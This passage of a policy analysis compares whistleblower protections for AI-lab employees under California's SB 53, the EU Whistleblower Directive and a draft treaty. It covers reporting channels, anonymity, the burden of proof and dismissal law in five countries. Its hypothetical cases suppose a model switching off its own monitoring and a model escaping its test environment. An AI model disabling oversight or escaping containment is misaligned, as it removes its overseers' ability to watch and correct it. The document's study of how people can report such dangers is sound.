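Supporters can reply that a law needs to protect only reports to vetted recipients, and only the information needed to show the violation. Such a law would not protect the engineer for passing anything to the rival. Some existing laws already help keep reported information confidential. SB 53 exempts employee reports from public-records requests, and officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to other parts of government. Under the Whistleblower Directive, authorities may not use or disclose trade secrets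 beyond what proper follow-up requires. Keeping those secrets safe also depends on the authority's own security.

The two models differ on how much an employee may send. The Directive applies the necessity test in Article 21, whereas SB 53 protects the disclosure of "information" to a listed recipient and does not expressly limit the amount. If Lena attached an entire research archive to her letter, the company could argue that most of it was unrelated to the violation, but it would have to find support for that argument outside the SB 53 clause.

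The reply is convincing for weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Twenty pages of logs and test results might take up a megabyte, a millionth as much. Investigators can examine the model on the company's own machines, so a law could deny protection to anyone who copied weights with very little loss.

Research secrets are harder to keep out of a report. A new training method might fit on one page. If a treaty bans certain research, an employee may have to describe the research to show that it is illegal. Under the MIRI draft, that description could go to a rival government, which might then use the method. The employee could name the team, the building and the dates and leave the technical details for inspectors to find. That would reduce the risk, but officials might ignore an allegation with so little detail.

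The EU Directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example when they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public interest. The same necessity test applies, and a warning that a model was escaping its controls would not need to include instructions for repeating the escape.

### What happens when a lab does defence work

Many leading AI companies now work for the military. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported in April that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had asked the company to refuse classified defence work. Google went ahead with a Pentagon contract. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms and that only Anthropic refused.

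The Whistleblower Directive leaves national security and classified information largely to national governments. Article 3 preserves each member state's responsibility for national security and its power to protect essential security interests. It excludes reports of breaches of procurement rules that involve defence or security, unless the relevant EU laws cover them. It also does not affect the law on classified information, and Article 21's protection from liability is expressly subject to this exception for classified information.

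These rules do not exclude a whole company because it has a defence contract. Suppose Omar's employer in Paris sells one version of a model to businesses and another to the French defence ministry. If he finds a flaw in the commercial version that the AI Act covers, he can report it under the Directive. If the ministry has classified the tests of the military version, French secrecy law decides whom he may tell about them, and he could face prosecution for telling the wrong person. He may also have no breach to report, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

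In practice, both versions may contain the same flaw. Omar could limit his report to what he learned from the commercial tests, but he would need to be sure that nobody had classified the flaw itself. He would want advice from a lawyer with a security clearance, but few engineers know one.

SB 53 leaves lawful federal activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk. More unusually, it also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A Pentagon contract that forbade staff to discuss a project with state officials could therefore take away Lena's right to write to the California Attorney General about it. The word "strictly" should keep the exclusion narrow. If the contract allowed reports to a federal inspector, for instance, she would keep her right to report to a federal authority. A federal statute, section 4701 of Title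 10, already protects defence contractors' employees who report substantial and specific dangers to recipients such as an inspector general or a member of Congress.

Treaty negotiators are unlikely to persuade any major power to let engineers send classified documents to foreign inspectors. But if the treaty excluded classified information, a government could exempt a project by classifying it. A compromise would require each state to name at least one authority, independent of the ministry running the project, whose staff are cleared to receive classified reports. This would help if a contractor was hiding a violation from its government, but much less if the government had ordered the violation.

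### Two possible treaty wordings

A narrow clause would void a contractual term only so far as it prevented or penalised a report to a named authority. A broad clause would void any term that restricted what staff could say about AI risks, to anyone. The MIRI draft is closer to the narrow clause because it voids terms that limit a protected disclosure, but it allows reports to any member state. The "Right to Warn" letter called for broader protection for criticism of companies.

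Either clause would let Lena write to the Attorney General. Only the broad clause would let Liguori publicly criticise Google's military work, or would have made Kokotajlo's refusal unnecessary. But it could also let an engineer publish a secret training method or an unpatched security flaw, if the publication concerned a risk. Few governments would accept that, and they would have good reason to refuse.

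This objection applies much more to nondisclosure agreements than to non-disparagement agreements, because criticism based on public facts reveals no secret. A treaty could therefore void nondisclosure terms only for reports to named authorities, and separately void any promise not to criticise a company's safety practices. Companies might object that people who settle a dispute sometimes agree to stop attacking each other, and governments might see public criticism as outside the purpose of a treaty about violations. If negotiators could keep only one of the two rules, they should keep the one on reports, because officials need confidential evidence more than public criticism.

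Even the narrow clause would need to do more than void terms. It should forbid companies to offer such terms or threaten to enforce them, with a penalty large enough to matter to a company that pays engineers millions of dollars in shares. It should also forbid companies to withhold vested pay from someone who refuses to sign. It should cover existing contracts, because otherwise most people now working on frontier models would remain under the old terms for years. Every confidentiality agreement could include a sentence naming the authorities staff may contact, much as the Defend Trade Secrets Act requires notice of the immunity it grants.

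The list of authorities would have to match the treaty. If a treaty body may receive reports directly, the United States would need to add it to the recipients listed in the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Otherwise an engineer in California could face a trade-secret lawsuit for using a channel that the treaty had created.

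## Where a report goes and who keeps it confidential

Even if no contract prevented her from reporting, Lena would have to decide where to send her evidence that a model had been switching off its own monitoring. She could go to the company, a national authority, an international agency or the public. She could report anonymously, without giving her name, or confidentially, in which case the recipient knows her name and must keep it secret.

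| Destination | Who learns the reporter's name | Who can act | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Managers or the staff who run the internal channel, unless the report is anonymous | Managers and directors, who can stop a test the same day | The company ignores the report or works out who sent it |
| A national authority | The officials on the case, and perhaps later a court | Regulators and prosecutors, within their legal powers | The danger breaks no law, or an official's questions reveal the source |
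| An international agency | The agency's intake staff | Usually only the member governments | The agency cannot protect the reporter's job, or it gives the name to a hostile government |
| The public | Everyone, unless a journalist keeps the name secret | Nobody directly, though publicity can put pressure on the company | Dangerous details spread, and the reporter may have no legal protection |

### Reports inside the company

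SB 53, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, requires large developers to run a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the reporter has accused.

A company needs something like a two-way mailbox to update someone who reports anonymously, but the statute leaves the design to the company. The statute also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. If Lena reported just after a quarterly briefing, the directors might not hear of it for almost three months. The exception for accused people covers only officers and directors, so a less senior manager could help handle a complaint about their own team.

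LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify anonymous reporters, especially if only safety staff can use the channel. SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify them. LawAI also worries that a company could put its in-house lawyers in charge, whose duty is to the company and not to the reporter.

The EU Whistleblower Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have internal reporting channels. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and give feedback within a further three months. It must also keep the reporter's identity from unauthorised staff, a duty that SB 53 does not spell out. But SB 53 guarantees covered employees at the largest developers an anonymous channel, while the directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. A treaty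 could require both confidentiality and an anonymous channel.

### Reports to the attorneys general of California and New York

Covered employees in California may also use the state Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate authority. During the initial review, officials must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential.

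California's hotline has a confidentiality rule, so LawAI's claim that the state's external channels have no confidentiality requirements seems too strong. But the rule is narrow. It applies to the initial review and to information that arrives through the hotline, so Lena may have lost its protection by writing a letter. The Attorney General may later pass her report to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 requires the office to consider certain risks before doing so, but the risk to Lena is not among them.

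The Attorney General's options depend on the report. Lena alleges a misleading statement, for which the office can seek a civil penalty. Omar, who fears that a model will escape from its test environment, may have no violation to report. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such a case and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over it.

Luskin complains that SB 53 does not make clear whether "Attorney General" means the California or the US Attorney General. The reference to the state hotline suggests California's, and the US Attorney General would presumably count as a "federal authority" anyway. Luskin also questions whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. That doubt is harder to dismiss, and LawAI shares it.

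California has not yet published figures on how many people have used these protections. The Attorney General's first annual report on them, with anonymised totals, is due in 2027.

New York has gone further by asking AI workers to come forward. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes an alert that Attorney General Letitia James issued in September. The alert named no company and directed anyone with inside knowledge to a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints. The state's RAISE Act is not yet in force, but James's office can already pursue fraud, hacking and poor data security.

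On 17 November, Attorney General James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A separate office in the Department of Financial Services registers developers and will oversee their incident reports. California also splits these roles between two offices. Companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, while most insiders will probably go to the Attorney General. Officials can learn most from an insider's report by comparing it with the company's own account, so the two offices in each state need to share what they receive. New York does not seem to have published the size of the new unit or the number of complaints from AI workers.

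### The EU AI Office's encrypted inbox

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI. Employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional connection to a provider can use it.

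The reporter opens a secure inbox without giving a name and submits a report in any official EU language, with documents if they have them. According to eucrim, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and states within fourteen whether it has the authority to handle the case. It then reports on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Meanwhile, officials can ask questions through the inbox, and the reporter can answer anonymously.

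According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. Such a small group should make leaks less likely, though it could struggle with a sudden rise in reports. AIWI helped draft the channel's policies and says it cannot verify how the protections work in practice. After a year, the Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or what came of any of them.

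An employee also has to choose the right form. The AI Office runs a separate complaints tool that anyone can use, even without a professional connection to the company, but Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that those complaints are not anonymous.

Article 16 of the Directive contains the main European rule on confidentiality, and AIWI reports that the AI Office has voluntarily committed to the same standard. Only authorised staff may learn the reporter's identity unless the reporter explicitly consents to wider disclosure. An exception applies when the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court proceedings, for example so that an accused manager can mount a defence. Before revealing the reporter's identity, the authority must warn the reporter and explain its reasons in writing, unless the warning would endanger the case. Member states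 must penalise anyone who breaches confidentiality.

### How a small team gives the reporter away

Article 16 also protects any information from which someone could deduce the reporter's identity. This is hard to do for AI safety staff, because only a few people may have seen a particular test result.

Suppose six people had access to the logs in Lena's report. If the company has no other clue, each has a one-in-six chance of being the source, or about 17%. But Lena has already complained to her manager. If that makes her k times as likely to have reported as each of her colleagues, and n people knew the facts, the chance that she is the source is:

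k / (k + n − 1)

With k = 10 and n = 6, the chance that the suspected employee is the reporter is 67%. If all 287 named contributors to GPT-4 had known the same facts, it would be about 3%. An employer that can dismiss staff at will may act on a 67% chance, and one time in three it would dismiss a colleague who hadn't made the report. The Directive also protects a reporter's colleagues, but SB 53 forbids retaliation against an employee "for disclosing" information, so a colleague who had disclosed nothing might have trouble relying on SB 53.

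Officials can keep Lena's name secret and still expose her by asking the company for the monitoring logs of one model on one day in March. They could instead request three months of logs for every model in internal use, or ask for the logs during a routine inspection. Both methods take longer, and the company would object to the wider request. If the danger is urgent, officials may have to make the narrow request and accept that the company will guess who prompted it.

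Companies could also better protect employees who report violations by opening the anonymous channel to all staff. SB 53 requires the channel only for covered employees, although LawAI thinks California's older law would probably protect any employee who used it to report a violation.

### Whether staff must go to the company first

Lena's complaint to her manager makes her the obvious suspect. A law that required employees to report internally first would put many of them in her position, unless the internal channel kept them anonymous.

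EU governments argued over such a requirement while negotiating the Directive. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a January draft, called the tiered use of channels "necessary" as a general rule, with exceptions. Its two reasons were that information should reach the people who can resolve a risk early and that public disclosure should not unjustifiably damage companies' reputations. Some governments kept reservations about the tiers.

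On 6 March, the governments' ambassadors in Brussels gave their negotiators more flexibility on this point, and five days later the negotiators settled the text with the European Parliament. Article 7 of the final compromise, which the Council of the European Union circulated that month under the same title, asks member states only to encourage internal reporting, where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting it sees no risk of retaliation. Someone who goes straight to an authority keeps full protection. SB 53 also leaves the choice to the employee.

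The argument about early resolution has some force for AI companies. If Omar has found a badly configured test environment, his colleagues can repair it in an afternoon, while an outside authority might need weeks to understand the problem. The argument about reputation is a reason to discourage people from going to the newspapers, but it does little to justify stopping them from going to an authority that keeps reports confidential.

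An internal-first rule would do the most harm where senior managers had ordered the violation. An employee who knew about a secret training run would have to alert the people responsible, who could then move the chips and delete the records. AIWI argues that strong external channels also push companies to improve their internal ones, since a company that wants to hear about problems first has to give staff a reason to report internally. The Directive's compromise therefore seems the better model for a treaty.

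### When an employee may go public

SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the public, and LawAI points out that this holds even when danger is imminent. Article 15 of the Directive protects them, but only in certain circumstances.

One is that the employee has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. An authority has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. An employee who reported to the company first would have waited about three months before that, for a total of up to about nine. A company could finish training a model and release it in that time.

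The employee can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success, for instance because the company might destroy evidence or the authority is itself involved. If Omar had good reason to think that a model would escape within days and that this would breach the AI Act, he could probably talk to a journalist in Paris and keep his protection, but SB 53 would not protect him for doing this in San Francisco.

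Supporters of a right to go public, such as the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, can point out that officials sometimes fail to act, and that OpenAI stopped threatening former employees' equity only after press coverage. The main objection is that nobody can take back a published secret. A newspaper also cannot inspect a data centre, and the duty of confidentiality in Article 16 binds those who handle reports at companies and authorities, not journalists. Someone who goes public anonymously and is later identified still keeps the Directive's protection against retaliation.

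Article 15 has the right structure for a treaty, but its deadlines are too long. A treaty could instead use fourteen working days, the time within which the AI Office promises to say whether it will handle a case. If an authority declined a report of serious danger, or had not answered within that time, the employee could publicly disclose the facts needed to show the danger.

### Meeting inspectors without revealing who reported

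An encrypted inbox is of little use to someone whose employer or government can film their screen or has tampered with their computer. To get around this, Baker and colleagues propose that in a country under inspection, all staff who might know something visit the treaty's inspectors.

The party under inspection would periodically send its relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors had physically secured. Each employee would talk to the inspectors privately for the same length of time, so that nobody watching could tell who had reported something. Inspectors could ask each employee to check the company's declarations about that employee's work, because an employee may know that a declaration is false without realising that it hides a violation.

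The declarations may contain secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the company load them onto a computer for employees to read. Representatives of both sides would supervise from where they could not see the screen. The inspectors would receive only a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint, to confirm that the employee had seen the same declarations the company made elsewhere.

A company might leave awkward employees off the list it gives inspectors, or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, test whether the people sent had the knowledge their jobs required, and check whether the team was a plausible size. Those people could also reveal the deception.

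Both sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose, and anyone handing over models, data or code would have to use a system that kept them confidential. The two sides could also agree on what inspectors may ask, and the company could then ask its staff whether inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets. This last safeguard looks risky, because a manager who may ask an engineer what the inspectors wanted to know can easily go on to ask what the engineer told them. A treaty would have to forbid that second question.

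The design becomes expensive at very large firms. Baker and colleagues mention the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which have around 100,000 employees each. If every employee made a half-hour visit four times a year, a developer with 500 staff would need 1,000 hours of interviews a year, less than one full-time interviewer could do. A firm with 100,000 would need 200,000 hours, or about 125 interviewers working 1,600 hours each. Baker and colleagues would limit the visits mainly to the most relevant employees, which could miss an electrician or accountant who knew about a hidden site. They think anonymous internet tools may be enough for people who aren't closely watched.

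The visits would also achieve nothing if everyone who knew lied out of loyalty. Equal visits hide who spoke, but the inspectors' later questions can still reveal what they learned. If they next ask about a file that six people have seen, those six are under suspicion again.

### Whether an international agency should take reports directly

A treaty could let employees report directly to its agency, or have them report to their own government, which would pass the information on. The EU already allows direct reports. Besides the AI Act tool, the Commission has one for its law on dominant online platforms and another for its law on illegal content and other online risks. The European Commission's *DMA whistleblower tool* describes the first of these. Under Article 6 of the Directive, people who report to an EU body have the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

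The EU is only a partial model for a treaty, because the Commission can enforce these laws against companies itself and a treaty agency probably could not. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* explains that even in the EU, the Commission's reporting tools do not replace national enforcement, and the right channel depends on which body is responsible.

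Governments would have reasons to want reports to go through them. Their own authorities can search an office, and governments would worry less about losing industrial or military secrets to foreign officials. Baker and colleagues think a state under inspection may trust a neutral agency more than a rival government, but such an agency could take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews.

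But a government can ignore a report, and one that is protecting a favored domestic AI company has a motive to. Many countries will also have no officials who can judge whether an alarming test result matters. One agency could employ experts for all of them. AI company insiders whom AIWI surveyed in 2025 wanted a dedicated reporting channel, and one wanted to feel certain that using it was "both authorized and appropriate".

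People report across borders when they trust the recipient. AIWI notes that people outside the United States received 20% of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021, although the SEC pays for useful information and the AI Office does not. An engineer in California can use the AI Office's tool, but the Directive protects the engineer against retaliation only if EU law governs the engineer's contract. SB 53 does not include the AI Office in its list of recipients. If Lena had written to Brussels instead of the California Attorney General, and the company had found out, she might have had no claim under either law for that report.

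If a treaty opened a direct channel without changing national law, employees who used it would be left in the same position. The treaty's drafters could avoid this by adapting Article 6 to require every member state to treat a report to the agency as it would a report to its own authority. Employees could then report to either one.

The drafters would also need a rule for passing reports between the agency and governments, which the MIRI draft leaves open. A sensible rule would require national offices to forward any report of a treaty violation by a fixed deadline, and would bar the agency and governments from giving each other the reporter's name without the reporter's consent. If only a few people could have known the facts, the agency should also be able to withhold identifying details until its inspectors can raise the matter as part of a wider check.

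## How differences in employment law weaken or strengthen protection

Whichever authority Lena reports to, her company may find out and dismiss her. What happens then depends largely on the employment law where she works. Suppose a treaty contained a sentence requiring each state to protect people who report violations from retaliation, and every member copied it into its implementing statute. The same sentence would then apply alongside different rules in each state about when a company may dismiss anyone.

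Under at-will employment, a company in San Francisco can dismiss Lena without a reason, and she can win a lawsuit only by showing that its actual reason was illegal. In Germany, Japan and China, a company generally needs an acceptable reason to dismiss an established employee, and must prove that reason if the employee sues. Lena could win there without mentioning her report if the company failed to justify the dismissal.

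Britain also requires a fair reason for dismissal, but only after a qualifying period. The government intends to cut this period from two years to six months on 1 January 2027, according to its *Factsheet* on unfair dismissal. The period does not apply to whistleblowers, so Lena could bring a whistleblowing claim from her first day.

### One dismissal in five countries

Say Lena has worked for three years at a company with several thousand staff. She reports a breach to a national authority, and three weeks later the company dismisses her, citing a restructuring. Assume each country's law protects the report itself.

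**California.** Under SB 53, Lena has to show only that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then meet a higher standard of proof to justify it. She doesn't have to prove that the restructuring was a sham, because California's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2022 for the state's general whistleblower law, which has the same test. The short gap between her report and the decision also helps, because since 2024 California has presumed retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a report that the general law protects. SB 53 appears to fall outside that rule, but Lena reported a violation, so she could use both laws. A case that reaches trial often takes two years or more.

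In Germany, a company that dismisses an employee in a restructuring after she reports a violation must prove that the restructuring removed her post and that it chose fairly between her and comparable colleagues. Germany's whistleblower act of 2023 adds a presumption of retaliation if she claims that the report was the reason. If she wins, the dismissal never took effect, and the company owes her the missed pay. Most such cases settle, often at or soon after a conciliation hearing in the first weeks. But if she doesn't sue within three weeks of receiving the written notice, the dismissal normally stands.

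**The United Kingdom.** A dismissal is automatically unfair only if the report was the "sole or principal reason" for it, as Meyer and Loxley (2026) explain in *Existence of factual dispute not of itself determinative of interim relief application*. If the restructuring was the company's main reason, Lena would lose this claim. Because she has three years' service, she has to produce some evidence that the report was the reason for her dismissal, and the company must then prove its own reason. An employee who has not completed the qualifying period has to prove that the report was the main reason, so the cut in that period to six months should also make proof easier for newer staff.

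Since 1 October 2026, employees have had six months instead of three to bring most tribunal claims, according to Osborne Clarke, a law firm, but they then face long waits. The UK government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) counted 70,000 open single claims at the end of June, 51% more than a year earlier. The average claim takes almost 60 weeks, according to a legal insurer's analysis in Solicitors Journal's *Employment tribunal backlog reaches crisis point*, and Blake Morgan's *Increasing concern about Employment Tribunal backlog* mentions reports of hearings in London and the south-east scheduled for 2030.

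**Japan.** Amendments to the Whistleblower Protection Act took effect on 1 December 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan 2026 guidelines update for Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). Courts must now presume retaliation if a company dismisses or disciplines someone within a year of the report, or within a year of learning of it if the report went to an outside authority, according to the official summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Act Partially Amending the Whistleblower Protection Act (summary)*. Under the Act, a retaliatory dismissal is invalid (Legal 500, *Changes to Whistleblower Protection Act Approved*), so Lena would keep her job. Japan's labour tribunals usually finish within about three months, though an ordinary lawsuit takes more than a year.

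The Japanese presumption does not cover a transfer to a worse post. The Japan Times reports that lawmakers also left transfers out of the new penalties because it is hard to prove that a report caused a transfer. Another gap that would matter for a treaty is that the act protects only reports about breaches of listed laws that carry criminal penalties or administrative fines. Japan's 2025 law on AI has no penalties. If Japan's statute implementing the treaty also had none, Lena's report would probably not qualify for protection.

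**China** has no general whistleblower statute for private employees, but its Labour Contract Law allows dismissal only on listed grounds, which the employer must prove. Lena would first go to a labour arbitration commission, a public body that normally has 45 days to decide, or 60 in a complex case. Either side can usually then take the dispute to court. She could ask for her job back. Otherwise the company would owe her double severance, which is two months' pay for each year of service.

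The law caps the monthly pay in that formula at three times the local average. If the average were 12,000 yuan, Lena would get at most 3 × 12,000 × 2 × 3 = 216,000 yuan for her three years, or about $30,000. For an engineer on $300,000 a year, that is little more than one month's salary. A company that wanted to dismiss her and expected the tribunal to refuse reinstatement could treat the payment as a minor expense.

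| | Who must prove the reason | How long it takes | Job or pay meanwhile | What Lena can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Lena first, then the company to a higher standard | Often two years or more to trial | Only by a court's temporary order | Lost pay, damages for distress, legal fees, possibly her job |
| Germany | The company | Months, or longer on appeal | Rarely before a first judgment | Her job and back pay, or a settlement |
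| United Kingdom | Mostly the company, once Lena has some evidence | Almost 60 weeks on average | Full pay, if she applies within seven days with a strong case | Uncapped compensation for her losses; rarely her job |
| Japan | The company, for a year after the report | About three months in a labour tribunal, over a year in court | Sometimes wages, by court order | Her job and back pay |
| China | The company | About two months in labour arbitration, then possibly court | Rarely | Her job, or capped double severance |

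Lena's case is easiest to prove in Germany, Japan and China, while California probably offers her the most money. None of the five jurisdictions gives her everything a dismissed engineer needs: a realistic standard of proof, an income during the case and enough compensation at the end.

### What a reversed burden of proof changes

The EU Whistleblower Directive has the simplest rule. Under Article 21(5), Lena has to show only that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

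The burden of proof decides cases in which the judge can't tell whether the dismissal was retaliation. A judge who thinks retaliation 60% likely will find for Lena whoever has the burden, as long as each side needs only to show that its account is more likely than not. Uncertainty is common in dismissal cases because the company has the emails and the planning documents. If it loses them or produces a vague memo, the doubt counts against the company under the Directive, and against Lena under an ordinary burden.

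The standard of proof can matter just as much. Suppose the judge is sure that Lena's report contributed to her dismissal, but thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. In California she wins, because the company must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and 60% falls well short. She would lose if the company only had to show that it was more likely than not. The Directive leaves this standard to national law, so two EU states could copy Article 21(5) exactly and decide the same case differently.

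Employers object that someone who expects to be dismissed can file a report first, so that the dismissal is presumed to be retaliation. This surely happens sometimes. A company can rebut the presumption with records made before the report, such as poor reviews or a dated list of posts to cut, and a company with a real reason will usually have them. A longer presumption also covers more legitimate dismissals. Japan's lasts a full year, so it would cover an employer that waited until the fourth month to retaliate, which California's 90-day presumption would miss.

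A 2025 review commissioned by the British government listed reversing the burden of proof among suggested reforms, according to BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform*. The suggestions also included awarding legal costs to whistleblowers who win, which British tribunals don't normally do.

### Two accounts of one dismissal at OpenAI

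Sayidali and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, saying she had sexually discriminated against a male employee. She denies this, and had opposed a product launch only weeks before her dismissal. The timing is consistent with both the company's explanation and retaliation. A court would want to know whether the male employee complained before or after she opposed the launch, who made the final decision to dismiss her, what that person knew, and how OpenAI had treated other managers who faced similar accusations.

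Both accounts could also be partly true. A manager might sincerely believe an accusation and still pursue it harder because the accused person had become a nuisance. An employee who had made a protected disclosure might then win in California, where the company must justify its decision if the disclosure was a contributing factor. In Britain, the same employee would lose the whistleblowing claim if the accusation was the principal reason for the decision. The executive would first have to show that her objections were protected disclosures. Opposing a launch is not always a report of a legal violation, and SB 53 sets a high threshold for reports of danger.

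A manager who resents a report can give a colleague misleading information about the reporter's work, and the colleague may then dismiss the reporter in good faith. Simmons & Simmons' *Employment Law Alert UK* (2025) describes a British appeal ruling on such "tainted information", in which the court refused to hold an innocent decision-maker personally liable but left room for a claim against the employer. That division seems right. In a related ruling, *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a whistleblower under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the decision. Treaty drafters should likewise focus on whether the report caused the harm, not on one manager's state of mind.

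### Pay while the case runs

A dismissed engineer with a mortgage may have to settle long before a court rules on the case. Interim relief is a court order that protects a person's job or income until that ruling, and Britain has the most developed version for whistleblowers.

Under the procedure described in Acas' *Interim relief*, a guide from Britain's workplace advisory service, the employee must apply within seven days of the job ending. A tribunal then briefly reviews the evidence and decides whether the employee has a "pretty good chance" of winning, which is a stricter test than being more likely than not to win. If so, the tribunal can order the company to take the employee back. A company that objects usually has to pay full salary until the final hearing without getting any work in return.

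Few employees win interim relief. The judge in the Employment Tribunal's *Mrs G Wilson v Diageo Scotland Limited* noted that the employee must prove every element at this stage, even though the burden may fall on the company later. Guidance issued by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) in June describes the success rate as low and says that these urgent hearings delay other people's. *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) reports that applications across Great Britain have risen from about 20 a year to about 20 a month, many with long submissions that appear to be AI-generated. The law firm DAC Beachcroft understands the guidance to mean 20 a month at most tribunal offices, which would be a much larger rise. Judges now normally allow three hours for each application, including the time to read the papers and give judgment.

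Employees can still meet the test. Meyer and Loxley report a 2026 appeal ruling that a tribunal can't refuse relief merely because the two sides dispute the facts. In October the government opened a consultation that runs until 8 January 2027 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Whistleblowing*, 2026). According to Osborne Clarke's summary, the government proposes extending the seven days to 14 for whistleblowers and asks whether the law adequately covers reports of AI risks.

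Employers can fairly object to the cost of being ordered to keep paying a whistleblower until a tribunal decides the case. *Island firms could face £200,000 salary bills under ‘draconian’ whistleblower law* (Darbyshire, 2026) reports the objection on the Isle of Man that companies could pay someone for years and then win. At a salary of £150,000, the average British wait of 60 weeks would cost about £173,000. Most of that comes from the backlog, since a decision within three months would reduce the cost to £37,500.

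SB 53's reasonable cause test looks easier to meet as written, but no published ruling has yet applied it to an AI company. In Germany, a dismissed employee can keep working while challenging the dismissal in court if the works council objected to it on certain grounds, but an AI company's German office may not have a works council.

### Private arbitration, damages and fines

Many American employers make new staff agree to take any future dispute to a private arbitrator. This forced arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a trial, but it usually means no jury, no public judgment and very little chance of an appeal. Without a public judgment, colleagues and officials checking a country's compliance with the treaty are unlikely to learn whether the law protected the person who spoke up.

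The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 limits what California can do alone, because it overrides state laws that disfavour arbitration. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that would have stopped employers from requiring workers to sign arbitration agreements. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in 2010 for whistleblowers under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the current federal AI bills would also bar mandatory arbitration clauses. Germany and Britain largely keep employment claims in public courts and tribunals, and Japan voids agreements to arbitrate future employment disputes.

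Awards vary as much as procedures do. The UK government's factsheet gives a median of only £6,746 for the 646 unfair dismissal awards reported by tribunals in 2023/24. Those were mostly ordinary cases, subject to a cap that the government is about to abolish. Reed Smith's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2025) notes that whistleblowing compensation already had no cap. But an uncapped award covers only what the employee lost. A good AI engineer may find another job within two months, so the loss could be small unless the tribunal counts unvested shares. Compensation may therefore do least to deter AI companies from dismissing the employees whom competitors most want to hire.

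Fines could fill that gap, but California's maximum penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI. A company at SB 53's $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. It could face a penalty a hundred times larger for failing to publish a required transparency report than for dismissing the employee who reported the failure. LawAI thinks damages from a private lawsuit could still deter retaliation. This is true only if the employee can afford to sue.

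Under Japan's amended act, a company that dismisses or disciplines a whistleblower can be fined up to 30 million yen (roughly $200,000), and the person responsible can be imprisoned for up to six months or fined up to 300,000 yen. The corporate fine would be only about 0.04% of $500 million, but a manager might worry much more about prison. However, the presumption of retaliation applies only in civil cases, so prosecutors would have to prove that a dismissal was retaliatory, and they may seldom try.

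### Staff whose visa depends on the employer

AI companies recruit heavily from abroad, and many of these recruits can stay only while they work for the company that sponsored them. In the United States, a dismissed worker on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. Britain also usually allows 60 days. Holders of an EU Blue Card, the equivalent permit in most member states, have at least three months.

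A court is unlikely to decide a retaliation claim within 60 days. If Lena held an H-1B visa, she could keep suing from abroad, but a court order reinstating her would be of little use until she got a new visa. Her family might also have to change countries and schools. Both she and her manager would know this while she was deciding whether to report.

California forbids employers to retaliate by threatening to report someone to the immigration authorities. But if a worker's visa depends on her job, a company doesn't need to threaten her, because dismissing her automatically starts the visa deadline. Paying her without giving her work might not preserve her status either. The MIRI draft treaty would stop a government from cancelling a visa as punishment, but it doesn't clearly cover a visa that runs out after a dismissal. Immigration law would have to provide the remedy, for instance by letting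 the worker stay and look for work until a court has ruled on her claim.

### Remote staff and staff abroad

An American company can employ someone in another country through a local subsidiary while managers in California direct the work. US courts have repeatedly held that federal whistleblower protection does not apply abroad.

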